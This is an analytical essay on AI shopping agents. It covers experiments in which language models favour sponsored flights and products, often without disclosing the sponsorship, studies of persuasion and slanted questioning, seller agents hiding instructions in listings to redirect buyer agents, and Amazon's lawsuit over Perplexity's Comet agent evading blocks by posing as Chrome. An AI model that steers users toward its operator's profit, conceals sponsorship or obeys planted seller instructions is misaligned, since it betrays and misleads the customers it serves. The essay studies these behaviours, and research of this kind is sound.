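*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. The customer gave a route and date but didn't ask for the lowest price. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

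Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to customers who seemed well off 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poorer. Rewording the company's instruction made no significant difference.

When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, frequently at rates above 90%.

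Another test came close to measuring *k*. The researchers varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000, and estimated how strongly each model responded to the customer's benefit and the company's. Most models responded to the customer's benefit, but they responded more weakly and less consistently to the size of the commission. Most also tended to recommend the sponsored flight to a degree that neither benefit explained.

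This suggests that the model with a single weight *k* is too simple. A language model may favour an airline because its instructions call that airline a partner, whether the commission is €5 or €25. If so, cutting the commission on fare C might do little to stop the agent from choosing it, and the operator would have to remove the instruction.

When a customer asked for one airline and the assistant brought up a sponsored alternative, the researchers found no false statements about price, journey time or stopovers. But the assistants didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and they left out prices 21% of the time.

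*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the experiment shows only that language models follow instructions. It also argues that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since a wealthy traveller may gladly pay more for Emirates than for British Airways. The second objection is weaker than it looks. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for better airlines should have favoured the cheap flight about as often as the expensive one.

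The blog is right that the experiment doesn't show ChatGPT or Gemini steering their actual users. But a platform that runs its own agent writes that agent's instructions, so it matters whether the underlying model will follow commercial instructions. In these tests, most models did after only mild encouragement.

### How well the result holds up

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The cheap flight cost $500 to $700 and the sponsored one $1,200 to $1,500. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models recommended it 53% of the time.

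However, small errors in method can change the exact rates a lot. As in the original study, another language model judged each answer, and at first the researchers gave some judges too little space to finish their hidden reasoning. Those judges returned blank verdicts, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was only 4.7%. Two other small mistakes shifted results by tens of percentage points. The replication still supports the claim that many models will follow a commercial instruction, but small differences between models mean little. Both studies also tested models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

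Users could protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. When they did, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time, and the OpenAI models never did. For the Lisbon request, the table would show A at €140 beside C at €165. But users have to know to ask for it, and the test gave the assistant only two flights. If a marketplace's search left out a fare, the table would not include it either.

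A comparison table also helps less when none of the options is suitable. In another test, a user described financial difficulty and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive loans. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 100 of their trials, and the open-weight models did so 96% of the time. A table of payday lenders might help the user find the cheapest one, but it might not show that borrowing from any of them is a bad idea.

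### Steering through conversation

In these tests, software judged the assistants' answers and nobody bought anything. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instead asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book they could keep. They randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

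| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

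Position had little effect in this experiment, but persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Evidence from search rankings may therefore understate the influence a platform gains when its assistant can talk to users.

With a warning label, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell slightly from 61.2% but stayed above half, and the drop wasn't statistically significant. This is a bad sign for rules that allow bias as long as the company discloses it.

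Whether persuasion left people worse off is less clear. In every group, between 30% and 39% of people kept their book when offered $1 instead, and the differences between groups were not significant. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably about as good as the others. A marketplace would choose which products to promote, and its customers could lose more if it chose those with the highest margins, as with fare C.

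A purchasing agent with permission to pay can buy the sponsored product without having to persuade anyone. If it stops to ask the user first, the operator can still influence the result through how the agent asks.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, used simulated shoppers to show how an agent can steer a choice the user left open. One language model asked the shopper a single question, and another recommended a product based on the answer, without being told which product was sponsored. In one example, two pairs of headphones had equal battery life, the sponsored pair was more comfortable, and its competitor was better on a third feature. The first model asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more. A shopper who cared mainly about the third feature could truthfully answer "comfort" and be recommended the sponsored pair, even though the competitor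 suited them better.

Across 40 test cases, the second model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time when the first model asked a neutral question. The rate was the same when the first model knew only that the platform would benefit from a sponsored sale. It rose to 70% when the first model had explicit instructions to ask about the sponsored product's advantage and leave out its competitor's. Those slanted questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none, but the recommendation always stayed within the shopper's stated budget.

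This was a small test by a single author with invented preferences, and only a deliberate attempt to mislead had any effect. It doesn't show that any shop does this, but it weakens the idea that asking before buying makes an agent safe. A marketplace's agent could ask the Lisbon traveller whether she would prefer a free suitcase or a free choice of seat, then use her answer to justify fare C without asking whether either was worth another €25.

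## Whether independent agents serve their users better

The operator of an independent agent doesn't collect the marketplace's €25 margin on fare C, so it has less reason to prefer that fare to the cheaper fare A. But agents with no stake in a sale can still choose badly when a user leaves something open, so the seller's incentive isn't the only problem.

Three experiments with models from 2025 help to test whether independent agents serve their users better. In all three, the researchers gave the agents no reason to favour a particular seller, so a hidden commission can't explain the agents' mistakes.

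### A mock shop with shuffled shelves

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop where AI agents bought everyday goods such as toothpaste and toilet paper. Each page showed eight products. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the products' positions and varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly assigned three labels: "Sponsored" for advertisements, "Overall Pick" for the shop's recommendations, and a low-stock warning. Random assignment let them separate a label's effect from the product's quality, since a recommended product on a real site may sell well because it is good.

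The main trials used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from the first half of 2025. Each model made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for each product, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. The chance that an agent buys a product is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score.

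For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.060 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by *e*^1.060, or about 2.9. If the model would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, it buys it 24.3% of the time with the label. The corresponding figures are 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The same scores imply that, after such a change, a seller could charge almost twice as much for a recommended tube of toothpaste and sell it as often as before. A higher price lowers Claude Sonnet 4's score by 1.623 times the change in the price's natural logarithm, so a price rise of *x* cancels out the label when 1.623 × ln(1 + *x*) = 1.060, which gives *x* = 0.92, or 92%.

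| Change to one product | Price rise that cancels it: Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the second row to the first | About 100% | About 100% | About 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | About a third | 67% | About a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Much of this behaviour is sensible. All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, and were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. Trusting a shop's recommendation is also reasonable, since a real shop knows which products customers return.

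The effect of position is harder to defend, because the product itself does not change. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner instead produced only half that increase.

### Steering an outside agent through the page

A marketplace can use these tendencies to influence an agent it doesn't own, without changing the agent's instructions. Suppose two fares to Lisbon differ only in price, at €140 and €165, and an agent weighs price and labels as Claude Sonnet 4 did. Without labels, it picks the cheaper fare about 57% of the time. If the marketplace labels the €165 fare "Overall Pick", the agent picks that fare about 69% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, because the weights come from choices among household goods.

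The marketplace could also sell the best positions. All three models were less likely to choose products labeled "Sponsored", but with Claude Sonnet 4 an advertiser would still gain far more from a top position than it lost from the label. The label reduced a product's sales as much as a 9% price rise would, while moving to the top row was enough to offset a price rise of about 100%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash the two effects nearly cancel, at about 13% for the label and 17% for the top row.

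Open interfaces wouldn't solve this problem. When the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, the order and the labels still mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product on the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. A platform that knew which agent was visiting could put its preferred offer wherever that agent was most likely to pick it. Columbia Business School advises sellers to consider which agent they want to appeal to as well as where their products appear.

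Users can only partly protect themselves with instructions. Telling the agents to ignore a product's position made little difference. When also told to put price first, the agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's recommendations, but position still had some effect.

An independent agent has a better remedy, because its own software controls what the model sees. The software could remove the labels, shuffle the offers, ask the model several times and buy whatever it chose most often. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* uses a similar method to measure which hotel features affect models' choices. It shows each pair of hotels in both orders, so that any preference for the first one averages out. A marketplace's own agent could do this too, but a marketplace that sells good positions has little reason to allow it, because shuffling would make those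 positions worthless.

Companies have since replaced the models in the main trials. Besbes and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, all from late 2025. Newer agents did better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but position still had a strong effect. The effect differed between companies and between versions of the same company's model. Wadi and Ma's results suggest that it may shrink as agents reason for longer, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

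The agents often bought a few products and ignored the rest, and a new version of a model could sharply change which products it chose. A user who never specifies a brand of toothpaste might start receiving a different one after an update, even though neither the user nor the shop had changed anything.

### What sellers gain by rewriting descriptions

Sellers can influence an outside agent without the marketplace's help. In a second experiment, the researchers recorded how often each model bought each of eight products over 200 trials. They then asked another AI model to rewrite the description of one randomly chosen product to appeal to the buying agent. The rewriting model was not allowed to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the new description.

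The new description raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made no significant difference in three-quarters of the cases, but in the rest the gains were often large. One phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a mousepad gained 21.8 with GPT-4.1.

A better description can help a buyer if it mentions something useful that the old one left out. The experiment doesn't show how often that happened. It also changed only one seller's description at a time, and the gains would probably shrink if every seller rewrote theirs. Still, the gains came without any change to the product or its price, so a seller may find it cheaper to rewrite a listing than to improve the product.

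### Agents that negotiate with sellers' agents

Descriptions matter less if an agent can question the seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers and businesses both have agents. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

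One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The experiment values a suitable order at twice the average price of the food and an order that misses any requirement at nothing, then subtracts the price paid. If flautas cost $11 on average and she pays $10, she ends up $12 better off if the restaurant is suitable and $10 worse off if it has no live music.

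With an ordinary search tool, agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got better results for their customers than buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu would have. They learned about seating and music by asking. When the search returned the three best matches for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

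Small open-weight models, which a user could run at home, had mixed results. GPT-OSS-20b beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market. Qwen3-14b did badly, sometimes stopping before it paid and sometimes buying far too much.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might normally do better. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged all of them, but this didn't improve its choices. Comparing many sellers is one of the main attractions of an independent agent, but these agents got little from it.

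One likely reason is that every model tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than making a better offer did. A developer could reduce the bias with a simple rule, such as waiting for five offers before choosing. But if messages pass through a marketplace, as they did in this simulation, the marketplace could decide whose offer arrives first.

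Bansal and colleagues also let some restaurants cheat by claiming false awards, making up reviews, warning of food poisoning at their competitors, or hiding instructions in their descriptions telling agents to choose them. The experiments revealed weaknesses across the models. An agent's independence does not protect against this, since the instructions come from a seller, not the agent's operator.

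The experiment tests agents' competence better than it tests the choices they make when a user hasn't stated a preference. Its customers stated every dish and amenity they wanted, and the agents had the goal of finding the lowest price. A real user might forget to mention live music, and the agent would then have to guess whether they wanted it.

### Weaker agents and worse deals

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each received $100 to spend in a December 2025 experiment. In interviews that lasted less than ten minutes, they told Claude what they wanted to buy and which of their belongings they wanted to sell. Their agents then haggled with each other in the company's chat channels, and nobody could step in or approve a purchase.

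Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had an equal chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees later exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus versions, where their agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

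People with the weaker model, Haiku, made about two fewer deals on average than people with Opus, and got worse prices. Across all four versions, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more for the same item than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

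Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average and Opus buyers $18.63. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45, probably because the two groups bought different things. The $2.45 estimate may also be somewhat high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have been better at finding bargains.

Participants showed little sign of noticing the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to prove that nobody could tell the difference. But an ordinary customer would probably find it harder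 to notice than these participants did, because they see only what their own agent bought and can't compare results side by side.

Instructions didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Buyers who gave such instructions didn't save a measurable amount. This is a problem for people who run their own agents at home, because they gain control over the instructions but often have to accept a less capable model.

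The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models and benefits if people believe a better model is worth paying for. However, Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed versions and published its estimates with margins of uncertainty, so the main result is fairly convincing for these two models.

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had guessed his taste correctly, but nobody had told it that he had the snowboard. No commission influenced the purchase, and asking him whether he already owned one would have prevented it.

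### How independent agents make money

Unlike the agents in these experiments, commercial agents have to bring in revenue, which can give their operators an interest in how the agents decide details the user left open.

| Source of income | What the operator gains from when the user leaves a point open |
|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Spending little on computing, while keeping the user satisfied enough to renew |
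| Advertising | Showing more advertisements, or choosing an advertiser's offer |
| Affiliate fee, which a seller pays for sending it a customer | Choosing sellers that pay the fee, and higher prices if the fee is a percentage |
| Commission on purchases made inside the agent | Choosing sellers that have joined the operator's payment system |

A flat subscription is the best of these for the Lisbon traveller, because the operator earns the same whether she flies on fare A or fare C. But it gives the operator a reason to stop searching early, for example after checking Orly but not Beauvais, because a shorter search costs less to run. At the $1.29 per task that WildClawBench measured for Claude Opus 4.7, sixteen tasks a month would cost more than a $20 subscription brings in.

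Advertising is poorly suited to purchasing agents. An agent that buys a ticket without showing its user anything has nowhere to display an advertisement, so its operator would have to interrupt the user with advertisements or let advertisers pay to influence which ticket it buys.

Affiliate fees usually tempt an operator less than a marketplace's own margin does. Suppose every seller pays the operator 3% of the price. The operator earns €4.20 on fare A and €4.95 on fare C, while C leaves the traveller €20 worse off. In the steering model, the operator would have to value its own euro almost 27 times as much as the traveller's before its agent picked C, compared with only 0.95 times for the marketplace. If the seller of fare A pays no fee, the figure falls from 27 to about four. The bigger danger with affiliate fees is therefore that the agent ignores sellers that don't pay them.

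OpenAI has tried several of these methods. Dots rely on subscriptions, but when OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each completed sale. OpenAI said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed, but that merchants selling the same product would be ranked partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. That may have made buying easier, but it also made users who left the choice of seller open more likely to get one that paid OpenAI. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements on its free and cheapest plans in the United States, and promised that they wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers.

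Google earns most of its revenue from advertising. In January 2026 it announced a trial that lets advertisers offer special discounts in AI Mode, its conversational search service, to people who seem ready to buy. A discount can be good for the user, but it may also make a better product from a company that doesn't advertise look expensive. Perplexity started selling advertisements in 2024 but has since moved back towards subscriptions, which gives it less reason to care which seller its users choose.

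Some operators also have financial ties to marketplaces. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and it had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Neither company is paid through these investments for sending shoppers to Amazon, and there is no public evidence that the investments have affected any recommendation. They might affect access more than recommendations, because Amazon now has a reason to offer OpenAI's agents better terms than it offers Meta's.

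### What separation from the seller changes

No public experiment seems to have given the same loosely worded shopping tasks to a marketplace's own agent and an independent one, so comparisons have to be indirect. The best evidence for independent agents is the flight test by Wu and colleagues, in which the company running the models encouraged them to favour sponsored flights. An operator that earns nothing extra from the expensive sponsored flights has no reason to encourage this.

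The errors in the mock shop and the simulated market have a different cause, the agent's bias towards the top row or the first offer. This bias doesn't favour any particular company until somebody learns to exploit it. Marketplaces and sellers are well placed to do so, because they can test thousands of layouts and descriptions on the same few models. Separating the agent from the seller removes the seller's control over the agent's instructions, but the seller still controls almost everything the agent reads.

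An independent operator with the skill and the motive can address this by shuffling offers, waiting for more replies and paying for a stronger model. These precautions all cost money, and users may not notice the improvements, so an operator funded by subscriptions could be tempted to spend less on them.

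## Whether platforms must let outside agents in

A marketplace that controls what an agent reads can also block the agent entirely. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity produced the first decision by a US federal appeals court on whether anti-hacking law helps a shop block outside agents. The court ruled for Perplexity in August 2026. But the decision didn't require Amazon to serve anyone's agent, and less than seven weeks later Amazon blocked Meta's Muse.

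### How Amazon and Perplexity fell out

The dispute began with an earlier Perplexity feature, Buy with Pro. In November 2024 it placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer. Amazon worried that these customers would have trouble returning goods, and Perplexity agreed to stop placing orders this way.

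Perplexity's Comet browser works inside the customer's own account. Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself, as Amazon's terms require. Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours a new version of Comet got round the block. According to Kaba, it did this partly by presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

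Amazon sued in November 2025. In its complaint, Amazon called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. Under the federal law, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission or exceeded its permission, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

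On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts until the case ended. She found that Perplexity likely needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. She relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that kept operating on Facebook for its users after Facebook had told it to stop. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused her order before it took effect.

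### Which computer talks to Amazon

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August, and its decision turned on how Comet works. When someone asks Comet's assistant to find toothpaste on Amazon, the process runs as follows:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
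3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send back an instruction.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The user's password stays on the user's computer, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organisations to support Perplexity. Like Chrome and Firefox, Perplexity's browser keeps a cookie that lets Amazon recognise the customer on the next visit.

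The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that sending instructions to a browser isn't the same as accessing the website it shows. The assistant couldn't be the offender either, because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean people and companies but not tools. The claim under California law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

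The same law also carries criminal penalties, so the court resolved doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. The judges feared that a ruling for Amazon could make Comet's users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers play an active part when they direct the assistant, and had compared users to intermediaries between Perplexity and the shop. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court left that argument unresolved.

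Amazon's point is somewhat persuasive when the user doesn't specify a product. If the user asks only for toothpaste, Perplexity's model picks the product in the third step. The court attributed the visit to the user but didn't decide who is responsible for that choice.

### Whether Comet shops badly

To keep its injunction, Amazon also had to show that Comet would cause harm that money couldn't repair. It argued that the agent might not choose the best price or product. The court found this evidence weak and abstract and was not convinced by Amazon's security concerns, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

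In one of Amazon's examples, Kaba writes, Comet didn't offer customers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way to them, which can bring the product sooner and save a parcel. This is a silent default, so customers who never saw the option couldn't object to losing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon has also complained that outside agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products that ignore their shopping history.

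But the examples show only that Comet can choose worse than Amazon's own pages on some points, not that it usually does. To test that, Amazon could have compared a few thousand of Comet's orders with orders from similar customers who didn't use Comet, counting returns, late parcels and missed cheaper equivalents. Even a bad result would not obviously have justified a ban, since people are free to choose a mediocre adviser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

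### What each side stood to lose

Amazon's best argument is that agents should identify themselves. A shop that can't tell an agent from a person can't limit a faulty agent, warn its customers or ask the developer to fix it. Kaba cites security audits in which Comet followed the link in an obvious phishing email and asked its user for bank details. Perplexity's terms also gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for their security. EFF's account of where passwords are stored partly answers the concern about the terms, but it describes how the software worked at the time, and Perplexity could change that without changing its terms.

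Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising. According to Courthouse News, it told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see advertisements and can't be talked into buying extras. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Perplexity also claimed companies have no right to discriminate against users over which AI they choose to represent them. Both sides may have a point, since Amazon has a financial reason to exclude a competitor's agent and a legitimate reason to want to know when one is present.

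The civil-liberties groups were more concerned about the law Amazon had chosen than about shopping. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that liability would discourage journalism and research, because anyone who kept studying a company's site after it withdrew permission by letter might be committing a crime. EFF gives the example of researchers who set up accounts with different race, gender or language settings to compare the housing offers each receives. Much of the evidence on Amazon's rankings came from similar methods, including the browser extension that Farronato and colleagues asked shoppers to install.

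The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* lists everyday tools that Amazon's reading of the law might also endanger, such as ad blockers, price trackers and screen readers. These all change how a customer sees a page without the shop's agreement.

These are strong reasons to keep anti-hacking law narrow, but weaker reasons to require Amazon to accept an agent's order. EFF's brief emphasises that anyone can view most of Amazon's pages without logging in. A purchase, however, needs an account, a card and a delivery address, and the shop must send goods, which it doesn't have to do for a researcher who records prices. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the decision as a win for "user control", although the decision gives users control only over whether their tools expose anyone to a hacking claim.

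### What the court left open

Amazon asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, and none of its judges asked for a vote.

The judges kept their ruling narrow. They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as trespass), and in a footnote they preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor adds that Amazon might claim that Perplexity interfered with Amazon's contracts with customers or broke copyright law's ban on bypassing technical locks.

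Contract claims have succeeded before. The data company hiQ won a ruling in 2022 that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was probably not hacking. Later that year a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, Ropes & Gray notes. In 2021 Southwest Airlines won an injunction against Kiwi.com, an online travel agency that sold its tickets without permission, by arguing that Kiwi.com had breached the terms of Southwest's website. For an airline that wants to keep out a purchasing agent, a contract claim is therefore more promising than one under anti-hacking law.

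However, Amazon's contract is with the customer, so it could take action against the customer. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks what Perplexity's victory means for its users. He thinks people would face many legal risks if they had to check their permission to visit every website. But he also sees why the law might respect a shop's clearly stated wishes, since operators need some power to repel attacks. Amazon seems unlikely to sue a customer over an ordinary purchase, but it could close the account, and the customer might then lose a Prime membership and years of purchase history.

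The law is also unsettled for agents that run in the cloud. The court left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant in a way that gave Perplexity itself access to Amazon's servers. Muse runs on a virtual computer that Meta provides for each user, so its requests to Amazon come from the cloud rather than from the user's own machine. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that this is closer to the situation the court left open. OpenAI's Dots also work mainly on a virtual computer in the cloud, so their legal position is less certain than Comet's.

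Under this rule, when a model buys a flight to Lisbon, its maker's liability might depend on whether the browser ran on the user's laptop or on rented hardware, even though the user's instructions and control over the choice of flight are the same in both cases. The rule favours agents that people run at home, because the user's own computer contacts the shop and there may be no separate operator to sue.

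Constantin reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the complaint, but at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge removed parts of the suit but let the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling was based on the evidence then before the court, so Amazon could still win against a version that works differently.

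### A right not to be sued and a right to be served

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in 1913 that people use the word "right" for different things. A person has a liberty to do something if they have no duty to refrain from it. They have a claim if someone else owes them a duty. For example, anyone may ask to enter a nightclub, but they have no claim to be let in, because the doorman has no duty to admit them.

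On the west coast of the United States, Comet's users now have something like a liberty to send the agent to Amazon. If they do so from their own computers, Comet's maker probably doesn't commit computer fraud. But users have no claim to be served, so Amazon can still detect the agent and block it.

Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, on the evening of 20 September, after Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon needed to recognise the agent to block it, but didn't need a court order. Neither company has explained how Amazon recognised it. Muse uses an ordinary browser, and Meta had announced that its visits would appear as the user's own activity, according to Search Engine Journal.

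| Legal position | Can the platform sue the agent's maker for hacking? | Can it turn the agent away? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Chesney's ruling of March 2026 | Yes, once it has withdrawn permission | Yes |
| The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2026 | Probably not, if the user's own browser makes the requests | Yes, by technical blocks or its terms of service |
| A voluntary agreement between platform and agent | No, while the agent keeps to the agreement | Yes, by refusing or ending the agreement |
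| A legal duty to admit agents | No, while the agent meets the legal conditions | Only for reasons the law allows |

If users have a liberty to use outside agents but no claim to have them admitted, shops look for signs of automation and agent makers hide them. A large company can keep releasing new versions of its agent, but an agent that someone runs at home may suddenly stop working. Agents that identify themselves are also at a disadvantage, because they are the easiest to block.

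### The conditions shops set

Amazon uses a file called robots.txt to list which pages automated visitors may read. Search Engine Journal found that on 22 September Amazon was using the file to tell 99 named agents to stay off the whole site, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, and a Google shopping agent. Agents can ignore the file, and Amazon couldn't name Muse in it because Meta had published no label for Muse to use.

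eBay's user agreement has long banned automated access without permission. In February 2026 eBay added wording that expressly covers "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models and any process that tries to place orders without human review. Shopify, which provides the software behind millions of online shops, put similar wording into those shops' robots.txt files in July 2025. It barred automated purchases without a final review step and directed developers to its own checkout tools.

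Both companies single out purchases that no person reviews, which is a reasonable concern. If a person must approve each order, the shop should receive fewer mistaken orders and disputed payments. But a final review does little about silent defaults, because it doesn't show which options the agent passed over. eBay's rule also covers more than unreviewed purchases, since an agent that asked its user to approve every order would still need eBay's permission to browse the site.

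Amazon wants outside agents to identify themselves and let sellers opt out, as it says its own Buy for Me feature does. The rule is consistent, but its effects depend heavily on who opts out. A small brand that refuses Amazon's agent loses some orders, whereas a new company's agent that Amazon refuses can't compare prices at the shop where many of its users buy most of their goods.

### How the commerce protocols admit agents

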